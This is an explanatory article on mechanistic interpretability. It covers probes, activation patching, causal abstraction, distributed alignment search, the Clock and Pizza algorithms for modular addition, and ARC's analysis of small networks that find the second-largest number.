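# Stating and testing the algorithms inside neural networks for language and vision tasks

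## How a proposed algorithm is tested inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain how a neural network turns an input into an output, as a series of steps that a person can follow. Developers design a training process that adjusts the network's internal numbers (its weights) until the outputs are right. Because nobody writes the steps themselves, somebody then has to discover what procedure the weights carry out. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a survey with contributors from many of the field's research groups, sets a practical standard for success. A person understands a network's mechanisms when knowledge of them helps to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal, such as controlling it.

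A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and one entry in the list is a neuron. Most of today's language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a separate list of activations for every token at every layer. The layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each of the tokens it has access to, then adds in a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Other components then process each token's list separately, and the model uses the final list to compute a probability for every possible next token.

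*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) observes that researchers in a sense already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, and that they can measure and change its activations with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. But these facts don't explain much, since a reader can't tell from a record of several billion multiplications why a model wrote "are" and not "is". Researchers want a simpler account that is still true of the network, and they have to state it precisely enough that an experiment could show it to be false.

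### What there is to specify

A claim about a network can specify three things. The input–output relation is the rule that determines which output is correct for each input. The algorithm is a step-by-step account of how to get from input to output, with named intermediate variables and the functions that link them. The location is the layer, token and neurons where each step happens. The neuroscientist David Marr drew a similar division in 1982 between computational, algorithmic and implementation levels. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use his scheme to argue that research on language models should prioritize the algorithmic level. Knowing the relation, the algorithm or the location does not by itself tell a researcher the other two, as three small examples show.

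Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. A short program can list every correct answer, but the list doesn't show which algorithm a network uses. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12 if the total was too high. A small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023 had learned a strategy based on the Fourier transform, a way of representing numbers as waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) studies a network that has to compute a² − b², again keeping only a remainder. Since a² − b² equals (a + b) × (a − b), the network could square both numbers and subtract, or it could multiply their sum by their difference.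 Both methods give the same output for every input, so testing outputs cannot show which one the network uses.

Researchers can specify much less of the algorithm for subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", a language model should favour a plural verb, so any good algorithm for predicting the next word has to use the subject's number. The effect of that one variable is known, but the choice between "are", "were", "hang" and other words also depends on the topic, the style and all the preceding text. Lepori and colleagues concede that naming the subject's number leaves open infinite possibilities for the other variables.

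Most people can tell whether there is a dog in most photographs, but no one can write the rule that leads from pixel values to the answer. Labelled photographs supply the answers for those photographs only. A researcher also cannot rely on how people do it, because the network may do it differently. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which image models recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them.

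### Probes and ablations

A researcher who has a variable in mind can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the variable from the network's activations. To find out whether a language model encodes the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, the researcher labels the subjects of many sentences as singular or plural, records the model's activations at some layer, and trains the probe to predict the labels. High accuracy on new sentences means that the activations at that layer contain the information. Labeling requires a well-defined concept, so, as Sharkey and colleagues point out, a probe can only find concepts that researchers already thought to look for.

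A probe can recover information from a network's activations, but this does not establish that the network uses that information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this would not be evidence that the pond represents the word. Lepori and colleagues found this problem in a small transformer they trained on two arithmetic tasks. Each input contained three numbers, a, b and c, and one task depended only on a and b, with c chosen at random. A non-linear probe still reliably recovered the irrelevant variable. A linear probe, which can only draw a straight boundary through the activations, generally did not, so the result depended partly on how powerful a probe the researchers chose.

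Researchers have to interfere with a network to learn what it uses. In ablation, they remove or overwrite part of the network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and see how the behaviour suffers. This gives causal evidence, but it is coarse. If a network that adds three numbers gives a wrong answer after an ablation, the missing part may have carried the first number, the third, or a running total, and the wrong answer alone will seldom show which.

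### Swapping activations between two inputs

An interchange intervention is more informative because it replaces the old value with a definite one. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and copies the activations at a chosen location. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, overwrites the activations at the same location with the copy, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Many papers call this activation patching. In an example from Sharkey and colleagues, copying activations from the prompt "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is" shows which components matter for the difference between "Rome" and "Paris". It cannot show which components determine that the answer should be a city, because that is true of both prompts.

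The swap can test a proposed algorithm because the same swap can be made in the algorithm and the results compared. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, a, b and c. The hypothesis is that the network first computes a + b, stores the result at some location L, and then adds c. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source input, the network normally outputs 6 and 15. The activations at L from the source run are then copied into the base run. If L stores a + b, this changes its value from 3 to 9 and leaves c at 3, so the network should output 12. An output of 6 would suggest that L has no effect on the sum, and an output of 15 would suggest that all the relevant information about the input passes through L.

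A single swap proves little because other hypotheses can predict the same output. Here, a location carrying b + c would also produce 12 (1 + 11), as would one carrying a + c (10 + 2). If the source is (4, 5, 9) instead, the hypothesis about a + b still predicts 12, but both rivals predict 15. Geiger and colleagues therefore ask for the network and the algorithm to match on every pair of inputs, which for three digits means a million pairs. Even a match on every pair would not show that L holds the sum. If L held a and b separately and a later layer added them, swapping in both digits would also give the predicted output every time.

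Causal abstraction is the theory behind this procedure. It treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a function that determines each variable from the ones before it. An alignment map assigns each variable of the algorithm a group of neurons, can leave some neurons unassigned, and translates each group's activations into a value of its variable. The translation is known in advance for the inputs and outputs. For an intermediate variable, Geiger and colleagues build it by running the same input through both models and labelling the group's activations with the value the algorithm computes. If two inputs produce identical activations in the group but different values of the variable, the alignment has already failed.

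The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network under that alignment when, for every input and every intervention that the map can translate,

translate(network after the intervention) = algorithm after the translated intervention.

In words, it must make no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then translates the result, or translates first and intervenes on the algorithm. Trained networks seldom satisfy this without exception, so researchers report a proportion, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Write N(base, L ← source) for the network's output on the base once location L carries the activations from the source, and A(base, V ← source) for the algorithm's output on the base once the variable V takes its value from the source. Then

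IIA = number of pairs for which N(base, L ← source) = A(base, V ← source) ÷ number of pairs tested.

If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and the formula reduces to ordinary accuracy. On a task with two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%. Under the theory, a researcher can also speak of an approximate abstraction once the score passes some cutoff, but the theory does not specify that cutoff.

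Geiger and colleagues work through one case where the score is perfect by construction. The task, hierarchical equality, is to decide whether two pairs of shapes are either both matched or both mismatched. (Triangle, triangle, square, square) is true because both pairs match, and (triangle, square, triangle, square) is true because neither does. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "the left pair matches" and "the right pair matches", and then compares them. Geiger and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer carry the left variable and four others carry the right. Three shapes in four positions make 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 combinations of base and source when one variable is swapped, and 531,441 when both are swapped, each from its own source. The network and the algorithm give the same output on all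 of them. Geiger and colleagues remark that looking at the weights of a network that has learned the same task from examples gives no insight into whether it implements the algorithm. Nobody knows beforehand which of that network's neurons to swap, either.

### Learning where a variable sits

Early work looked for each variable by trying one group of neurons after another. This search is slow, and it assumes that each variable has its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with only two hidden neurons to show how that assumption can lead to the wrong conclusion.

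A network with two hidden neurons computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the input (p, q) by 20 degrees to get its two hidden activations, adds them, subtracts 1.8, and answers "true" if the result is above zero. It gets all four possible inputs right. The hypothesis is that one hidden neuron stands for p and the other for q. To test it, the first neuron's value in a run on the base input (false, true) is replaced with its value from a run on the source input (true, true). The algorithm predicts "true", since p is now true and q was already true. In the network, the first neuron takes the value 0.60 from the source and the second keeps 0.94 from the base, so the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false". The hypothesis seems to fail, but each variable is spread across both neurons. If the activations from both runs are rotated back by 20 degrees, the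 first coordinate is swapped, and the activations are rotated forward again, the result is 0.08 and the network answers "true", as predicted.

Distributed alignment search turns this trick into a general method. It looks for a direction, or a set of directions, in the space of activations and swaps only the part of the activations that lies along them. If h is the list of activations at the chosen location, and P is the matrix that keeps only the part of a list lying in the chosen subspace, the base run continues with

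new h = P · h(source) + (I − P) · h(base),

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list as it is. Everything outside the subspace stays as the base left it. To find the subspace, the researcher prepares many pairs of inputs, has the algorithm compute the correct output after each swap, and lets gradient descent (the step-by-step error reduction that also trains networks) adjust the rotation until the network's outputs come as close to those answers as they can. The network and the algorithm both stay frozen, and only the alignment changes.

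The researcher still picks the layer and the number of dimensions, though a later variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the number of dimensions too. Most of this work uses rotations and other linear maps. These are convenient, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) gives another reason to use them, which is that a successful test shows less when the alignment is more flexible and non-linear.

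Geiger, Wu and colleagues applied the method to a network trained on hierarchical equality, with random vectors in place of shapes. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, distributed alignment search reached an IIA of 100% in the first layer for the algorithm with both equality variables. The best alignment from a search over groups of neurons reached 60%. By the third layer, the IIA of the learned alignment had dropped to 50%, presumably because the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer. A rival algorithm, which keeps the identity of the first object and does the rest of the computation in the last step, scored about 50% in every layer. These scores are the best of three runs and were measured on the data used to train the alignment, so they are better evidence that a good alignment exists than that the method would find one reliably.

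A second rival algorithm came much closer, scoring between 85% and 99% in the first layer. It has a single variable, "the left pair matches", and its final step uses the two objects on the right directly. The high score is expected because any network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so this coarser description of the network can be as true as the finer one.

The same paper has an example of the side-by-side problem from the three-digit sum. The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For example, "someone in a taxi" implies "someone in a car", and a negation reverses the direction. An algorithm with one variable for the negation and another for whether the first word implies the second reached 100% in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers. Geiger and colleagues then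 searched inside the subspace for the second variable and could split it almost perfectly (97% to 98%) into two parts, one for each word's identity. The subspace was therefore closer to a record of the two words than to a stored judgement about them. When they searched the equality network in the same way, looking for the identity of the first object inside "the left pair matches", they got 51%, no better than chance. That result supports the claim about an abstract equality variable considerably more than the 100% alone.

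Geiger and colleagues also ran the search on networks with random weights. The score did not rise above chance in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as evidence that the method cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The small networks support that conclusion, but the result for very wide layers casts doubt on it, and later work on subject–verb agreement examines this problem further.

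### Why the algorithm has to come first

Every test described so far starts with an algorithm that somebody has already written. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where", because researchers first propose an algorithm and then search for where it sits in the network. Lepori and colleagues write that causal abstraction requires a complete causal graph, which describes how inputs lead to predictions and includes all the interactions between intermediate variables. They consider this "impossible for most real-world tasks", including language modelling. Their own method, circuit probing, requires a single variable instead.

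An algorithm can be "complete" without naming every variable in the network, as long as it gives a definite output for every input and every swap. The algorithm with only "the left pair matches" qualifies, even though it names one intermediate variable and lumps the rest into its final step. But the researcher must know the correct output after a swap, and in open-ended prediction even that is too much to specify. For example, if a researcher imports "singular" into a model given "The keys to the cabinet", the hypothesis rules out "are" but doesn't determine whether the model should now produce "is", "was" or "hangs". Testing only whether the model assigns a higher probability to "is" than to "are" restores a definite prediction, but it ignores everything else the model does with the sentence.

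Muratore and Mathis reach a similar conclusion from the formula for interchange intervention accuracy. They note that it uses only the output the algorithm gives after the swap, not the algorithm's variables or graph. Yet investigators currently write the whole algorithm as a working program before studying the model that supposedly implements it, so the approach works only for behaviours that someone can write such a program for. They propose specifying the expected answers directly. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) go further and try to learn the high-level model from measurements of the low-level system, with guarantees that hold under particular assumptions about its causal graph. Both proposals are recent, and most of the evidence so far comes from researchers who wrote the algorithm first.

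Researchers mostly choose tasks that suit the test. Eberle and colleagues call finding suitable tasks a key challenge, because a task must be complex enough to support specific hypotheses but also have known correct answers and known strategies. They suggest finding a route through a graph, since a model can be compared with several textbook search procedures. Geiger, Lu and colleagues used a dataset of templated sentence pairs full of quantifiers and negations ("every baker eats no bread" is typical), with each pair labeled by a program based on formal logic. That program is itself a candidate algorithm, so they had a complete one to test without having to guess how language works in general. On the hardest fair version of the task, BERT scored 88% and an LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 46%. Using interchange interventions, the researchers found part of the program's structure in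 BERT and none in the LSTM.

A proposed algorithm is only a hypothesis until it is tested. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers regrettably often confuse hypotheses with conclusions. They point to convincing interpretations that later turned out to be false, and to cases where different methods gave different explanations of the same phenomenon. They want explanations judged by whether they make good predictions about the network's behaviour. A researcher can use an explanation to predict the effect of an intervention or to predict unusual failures, or can replace part of the network with a handmade substitute and check whether the network still works. A more demanding test is to use the explanation for an engineering goal and compare the result fairly with other ways of reaching that goal. Sharkey and colleagues say researchers seldom do this on tasks that were not chosen to favour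 their method.

Small networks and artificial tasks make most of these checks practical. When researchers have set the weights by hand, or compiled them from a program, they know the true algorithm and can see whether a method recovers it. Sharkey and colleagues compare such networks to the fruit flies and mice of biology, which are useful to study because so many laboratories know them well, and they regret that the field has not yet agreed on a network to share in this way. They also warn that working only on toy models, or on a few selected subtasks of larger models, may favor methods that fail in the realistic settings where safety is at stake.

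## Number tasks in very small networks

Arithmetic with remainders is an exactly defined task. All the questions and answers fit in one table, and a single-layer network can learn to get every answer right. Yet researchers have found several different methods inside such networks, including some that nobody had written down beforehand.

### Squares or sums

Lepori and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute the remainder when a² − b² is divided by 113. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate symbol with its own learned list of activations (an embedding), so nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The researchers trained the network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it scored 100% on the rest.

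A network can compute a² − b² modulo 113 in at least two ways. For a = 12 and b = 5, a network that squares both numbers gets 144, which is 31 modulo 113, and subtracts 25 to get 6. A network that multiplies the sum by the difference gets 17 × 7 = 119, which is also 6 modulo 113. If the network squares, its activations should encode a² and −b², and if it multiplies, they should encode a + b and a − b. An interchange intervention can distinguish the two methods. With (10, 4) as the source input, swapping the activation at a location that stores a² should change the output to 100 − 25 = 75, while swapping it at one that stores a + b should change the output to 14 × 7 = 98.

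Lepori and colleagues looked for all four variables just after the attention heads, at the last token, where the network makes its prediction. They used ordinary probes, interchange interventions and circuit probing. For the interchange interventions, they used the variant of distributed alignment search that also learns the number of dimensions. Circuit probing searches for a subset of the weights whose output groups inputs by the value of a variable.

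| Variable | Linear probe | Circuit probing | Interchange interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a² | 100% | 99% | 98% |
| −b² | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| a + b | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| a − b | 0% | 1% | 1% |

The linear probe and the interchange interventions are weaker evidence for squaring than they look. Since a² depends only on a, any probe that can identify a can also output its square. Lepori and colleagues trained another network on a² + b, which doesn't require b², and a linear probe still recovered b² with 100% accuracy. The interchange test can't distinguish a stored result from stored inputs, as with the three-digit sum. A network that stored a and b unsquared and later multiplied their sum by their difference would also pass.

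Circuit probing closes much of this gap. Its classifier gets only one labelled example for each square. If that example has a = 2, the classifier must put a = 111 in the same class, because 111² also leaves a remainder of 4. If the activations only recorded which number a was, the classifier would be right about half the time, but it was right 99% of the time. For b², which the a² + b network doesn't use, it scored 54.9%, close to chance, so the method doesn't find such a grouping for every quantity it tests.

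Ablation adds less evidence. Removing the weights that circuit probing picked out for either square cut accuracy to under 1%, but each set contained 53% of the parameters, so removing that many weights was likely to cause a collapse anyway. The method picked out no weights for the sum or the difference. The researchers also erased everything a linear probe could use to recover a variable. Accuracy fell to 1.8% when they erased either square and to about 35% when they erased the sum or the difference. They count these results as weak support.

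Further training also suggests that the network already represented squares and not sums. It learned to compute a² faster than a new network did, and a + b more slowly. The network may have learned squares because squaring a symbol takes only a look-up with 113 entries, whereas a + b depends on both numbers at once.

So the network probably squares a and b. It must then combine a² and −b² and take the remainder, and none of these tests shows how it does that.

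### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already studied addition modulo 113 on its own. Their main network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads followed by a layer of 512 neurons. It reads two numbers, a and b, and an equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

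The algorithm they found in the weights treats numbers as angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The remainder needs no separate step because a full turn leads back to the start. With 113 numbers, the network can also space them so that each step is k/113 of a turn, for some whole number k. The angle per step, in radians, is

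w = 2πk / 113.

The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the neurons then combine them using the school identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) · cos(wb) + cos(wa) · sin(wb).

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer c a score (a logit), and the highest score wins:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc).

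The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer. With a single value of k, however, some wrong candidate is only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of k, called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The candidate that is too high by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but at frequency 35 it is almost half a turn off and scores −0.99. If the five frequencies count equally, this candidate's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

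Nanda and colleagues worked out this algorithm after noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell periodically with the inputs. A Fourier transform of the embeddings showed that only 6 of 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used 5 of those. Most of the remaining work consisted of checking the algorithm.

The researchers could check the algorithm directly against the weights. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the scores was almost entirely made up of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five key frequencies. Along each direction, the predicted cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. A weighted sum of the five cosines also accounted for 95% of the variance in the about 1.4 million scores, one for every combination of a, b and c.

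The strongest evidence comes from replacing parts of the network with the formulas. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a short expression in sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with the expressions didn't change accuracy and raised the loss (the error that training minimizes) by 3%. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, but removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When the researchers removed only the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

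The account also made sense of grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities during training: the loss using only the key frequencies, and the loss on the training data without them. Up to about epoch 1,400, the network memorized its training pairs. From then until epoch 9,400, its performance on the training data depended more and more on the key frequencies, although the ordinary loss hardly changed on either the training pairs or new ones. Weight decay, a pressure towards small weights, then removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. The mechanism had been changing gradually well before this jump. Lepori and colleagues saw something similar in their a² + b network. Circuit probing recovered a² with over 90% accuracy before epoch 10,000, but the network reached near-perfect accuracy on new pairs only around epoch 17,500.

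### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that even a network similar to Nanda's may not add by rotation. They trained networks on sums modulo 59 and compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with one whose attention they had fixed so that it did not depend on the input. Both networks learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers in circles. The ordinary transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues described, which the paper calls the Clock.

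The Clock algorithm has to multiply, because its formulas contain products such as cos(wa) · cos(wb). Attention can compute these products, since a head multiplies the contents of one token by a weight that may depend on another. Fixed attention can't do this, because its weights don't depend on the tokens. The network can still average the two embeddings, and the Pizza algorithm starts from that average.

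On a 12-hour clock face, the average of two numbers is the point halfway between them. For the pair (4, 4) that point is on the rim at 4 o'clock. For (3, 5) it lies in the same direction but a little further in, and for (2, 6) it lies halfway to the centre. All these pairs add up to 8, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line. The region closest to each line is a pair of opposite slices, which explains the name, and to add two numbers the network only has to determine which pair of slices contains the midpoint. In symbols, the midpoint is

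cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor gives the direction of the line, at half the angle of the sum. The first gives the distance from the centre, and its sign gives the side. To reach the answer, the network must ignore the side and double the angle. Zhong and colleagues show that it can do both with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. At 30 degrees, for instance, the left side is 0.37 and the right side is 0.5. Ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily. The two algorithms then score a candidate c as follows:

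Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The additional factor in the Pizza depends on the distance between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, where w is 30 degrees, four pairs that all add up to 8 get these scores:

| Pair | Clock, correct answer | Clock, best wrong answer | Pizza, correct answer | Pizza, best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 |
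| (3, 5) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| (2, 6) | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| (1, 7) | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

The Clock works equally well on all four pairs. The Pizza has a smaller margin the further apart the numbers are, and it fails on (1, 7) because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, which puts their midpoint at the centre. The midpoint of (2, 8) is also the centre, so it can't be used to distinguish the two sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but for a pair 29 steps apart the factor is only about 0.03.

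Networks compensate for this weakness by running several copies of the pizza algorithm at once, on circles with different spacings. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8% overall and fell to zero at particular distances between a and b. When they kept three circles, made from the six strongest directions in its embeddings, its accuracy was 91.4%. They also found circles on which each number's angle was doubled, so that opposite numbers such as 1 and 7 would coincide. These extra circles suit the pairs that the main circles handle badly, but they contributed little to the final answers. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early in training and that weight decay later made them mostly redundant.

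Interchange intervention accuracy counts only answers, so it could easily miss the difference between two algorithms that both answer correctly. Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores instead. Their main measure, distance irrelevance, is

average spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same a − b ÷ spread over all pairs.

Under the Pizza, pairs at the same distance get similar scores, so the ratio is low. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer. Another test compared how the scores respond to a tiny change in the embedding of a and to the same change in the embedding of b. The Pizza starts by averaging the two embeddings, so the two responses should be identical. Under the Clock, each response depends on the other number. The similarity between the responses was 99% in the fixed-attention network and 33% in the ordinary one.

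Finally, they compared both formulas with the scores of the fixed-attention network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained over 99% of the variance, but the Clock formula explained about 75% even though it was the wrong algorithm. A good fit is therefore convincing only when a rival formula fits worse, and nobody had a rival formula to test before this paper.

Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention depended on the input and trained many more networks. As this share increased, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock. Wider networks needed more input-dependent attention to switch, perhaps because extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention. Networks near the boundary may use the Pizza for some circles and the Clock for others.

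These two algorithms account for only part of what Zhong and colleagues found. Of the one-layer networks that reached 100% accuracy, 34% arranged their numbers in clean circles. In networks with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Others arranged the numbers along lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the algorithms in those networks for future study.

### One algorithm or several

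Later researchers have looked for what the solutions have in common. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the Fourier account from modular addition to other groups, which are systems of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of shuffling a few cards. The proposed algorithm represents each operation with a matrix instead of an angle and multiplies the matrices. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind solutions that use different numbers of frequencies. Earlier work had found three to eight frequencies in small transformers, while simpler one-layer networks adding modulo n used about n/2, which is every frequency available.

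A claim like that doesn't contradict the measurements of Zhong and colleagues. Whether a Clock network and a Pizza network run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description of the algorithm is. "Represent the numbers on circles, find the angle of the sum and compare it with every candidate" describes both. Adding the step that combines the two numbers makes the description fit only one of them. The more abstract description holds for more networks but predicts less about each. For example, it would not predict which pairs of numbers a network is likely to get wrong.

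*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies two-layer networks without attention and explains why a network ends up with particular frequencies. It attributes them to a lottery-ticket mechanism, in which features that happen to have a favourable random start come to dominate during training. Two networks with the same design and data can therefore differ simply because they started from different random weights.

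An exact relation also doesn't guarantee that anyone can propose an algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) studies a range of modular operations, some of which have no known analytical algorithm to compare a network with, so it uses statistics of the weights instead. For modular addition, a few frequencies dominate, while for multiplication the weights tend to favor either cosines or sines. These statistics track the progress of training but don't show how the network computes its answer.

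Networks also differ in how they solve tasks other than modular arithmetic. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examines 30 recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, all with perfect accuracy. For each network, it reports the smallest set of components that carries the task's variable well enough to meet a threshold. At one threshold, this set had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The number could also change during training while accuracy stayed the same.

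### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The work on modular addition is among the most complete in the field, but a formula that explains 95% of the variance leaves 5% unexplained, and there is no obvious point at which a network counts as fully understood. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, has proposed such a point. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC believes that it more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but it has failed to reach that level of understanding for the next largest on which it has spent substantial effort, which has 432.

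ARC defines an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning an estimate deduced from the weights. Running the network on a thousand random inputs and counting the errors also gives an estimate, but this method generalizes from examples and doesn't explain why the network works. A mechanistic estimate can be very crude. If a network has to choose between ten positions, an estimate of 10% accuracy requires no analysis. ARC therefore grades estimates in two ways.

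The simpler method compares an estimate of a network's accuracy with one from random sampling. Given the same amount of computation, the first estimate should have a squared error no larger than that of the second. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic procedure can always achieve this, given suitable advice about the network.

The stricter method, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much remains unexplained. A yes-or-no check with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within 1 part in 2,048 adds 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2 to the 11th power. The method also adds whatever is still surprising about the network's accuracy after the explanation. ARC calls a network fully understood when the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network, which is roughly how far training had to narrow down the possible weights.

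### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 2, 5, 3 the answer is the third position. A programmer can write the algorithm in a few lines: go through the list, remembering the largest number and the runner-up so far, along with their positions. The networks are recurrent. After reading each number x, they update a short list of hidden activations h by

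new h = ReLU(W · h + v · x),

where W and v hold weights and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position.

The smallest network that ARC discusses reads two numbers and has two hidden neurons and 10 parameters. With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the network only has to compare them. In a perfect version that ARC built by hand, the first neuron subtracts the first number from the second, and the second neuron does the reverse. After reading 3 and then 5, the neurons hold ReLU(5 − 3) = 2 and ReLU(3 − 5) = 0. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, here 2, and the score for the second position is −2, so the network correctly picks the first position.

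The trained network only approximates this. Because it consists of ReLUs without constant terms, the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges, and in each wedge the difference between the two scores has the form

p × (first number) − q × (second number),

with p and q both positive. If p and q were equal everywhere, the network would never make a mistake. ARC found six wedges. In four of them p and q differ, but always in the direction that keeps the answer correct. In the two others they have to be nearly equal, and they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048. A little geometry turns this into an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate ARC measured. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

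The surprise comes to about 40 bits. ARC checked the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 (14 bits), which of the two coefficients was larger in four wedges (4 bits), and the two near-equalities (22 bits). Training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so plausibly about 40 bits of optimization went into the network too. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. The comparison is loose because nobody has an exact figure for the optimization. The method also doesn't scale, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps the network performs.

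The 32-parameter network has four hidden neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. An explanation that checked every wedge would already need too much computation, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle many wedges together. Its estimates were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network, but says this is less clear. The analysis was good enough to build an improved network by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

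The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers and has an accuracy of 95.3%. Here ARC looked for recognisable quantities among the activations, as other interpretability researchers would, and found some. Two of the neurons, numbered 2 and 4, keep track of the largest number so far. After some rescaling, their weights are close to 1, −1 or 0, and the updates are approximately

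new n2 = ReLU(n2 + n4)

new n4 = ReLU(x − (n2 + n4)).

Let M be the sum n2 + n4 before x arrives. It can't be negative, so the new n2 is just M. For the new n4, ARC uses the identity ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b. If a is larger than b, both sides equal a − b, and otherwise both are zero. The new n4 is therefore max(x, M) − M, and the two neurons now add up to

M + max(x, M) − M = max(x, M).

The sum started at zero, so at every step it equals the largest number so far, or zero if all of them were negative. For the list 2, 5, 3, 7 the neurons take these values:

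| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

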